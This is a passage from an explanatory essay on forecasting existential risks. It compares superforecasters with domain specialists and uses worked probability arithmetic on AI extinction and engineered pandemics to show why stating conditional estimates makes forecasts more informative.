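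Specialists in both AI and hydrogen expected faster change in their own field than the superforecasters did. The specialists' forecasts were better for AI and worse for hydrogen, so the results give no general reason to prefer either group. Each of the four AI results, taken alone, favours the specialists' forecasts by a factor of between about two and four. Together they favour the specialists by much less than the 65 to one or so that independent results would give, because all four depended heavily on how fast AI improved in general.

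The Forecasting Research Institute compared each person's short-range accuracy with their estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. This may be partly because 38 questions are too few to separate skilled forecasters from lucky ones. Even a strong correlation would not show that skill at forecasting hydrogen prices carries over to forecasting extinction. More questions will be settled in 2030, including one on how many public health emergencies will have killed at least 10,000 people.

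### Forecasts with a condition attached

A forecaster can also say in advance what would change an estimate. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, they more than quadrupled that estimate when they assumed that artificial general intelligence (a system roughly as capable as people at most kinds of work) or AI with a similarly transformative effect would arrive by 2070.

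The overall figure is an average of the estimates with and without the condition, weighted by how likely the condition is, as in Ord and his co-authors' formula for flawed safety arguments. Suppose one forecaster holds the median view, with a risk of 0.38% overall and four times as much, 1.52%, if the condition is met. She can't consistently give the condition more than a 25% chance, because at 25% it accounts for all of the 0.38%. If she gives it 20%, her estimate without the condition is about 0.1%. If the surprising progress in AI since 2022 then persuades her that the condition has a 40% chance, her overall estimate rises to 0.67%. Others can see why it rose, and they can accept the progress but dispute the 1.52%, or argue that success on mathematical problems is weak evidence of when general intelligence will arrive. If she had announced only the new figure of 0.67%, nobody could tell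 how much of the increase came from evidence rather than alarm.

The same method works for disease. A forecaster might put the annual chance of an engineered epidemic that kills a million people at 0.5%. She would raise it to 2% if companies that make DNA to order stopped checking what customers order, and she gives that a 10% chance. Her estimate if they keep checking must then be about 0.33%. A regulator can learn from these estimates, but not from the 0.5% alone, which change to prevent and roughly how much it matters.

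The companies might stop checking only in a world where governments had become careless about laboratories in general, and much of the extra danger might come from the laboratories. Forcing the companies to keep checking would then save fewer lives than you would expect from the gap between 2% and 0.33%. The forecaster therefore has to tell the regulator whether she means that an end to checking would cause the extra danger or only be a sign of it.

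Stating both estimates also makes it possible to identify a forecaster who reacts only to bad news, without waiting for an epidemic. If the companies keep checking, the estimate in this example should fall from 0.5% to 0.33%. A forecaster who would raise it to 2% if the checks stopped but leave it at 0.5% if they continued has given inconsistent figures. The reinsurers who adopted RMS's increases more readily than its reductions reacted in a similar way.
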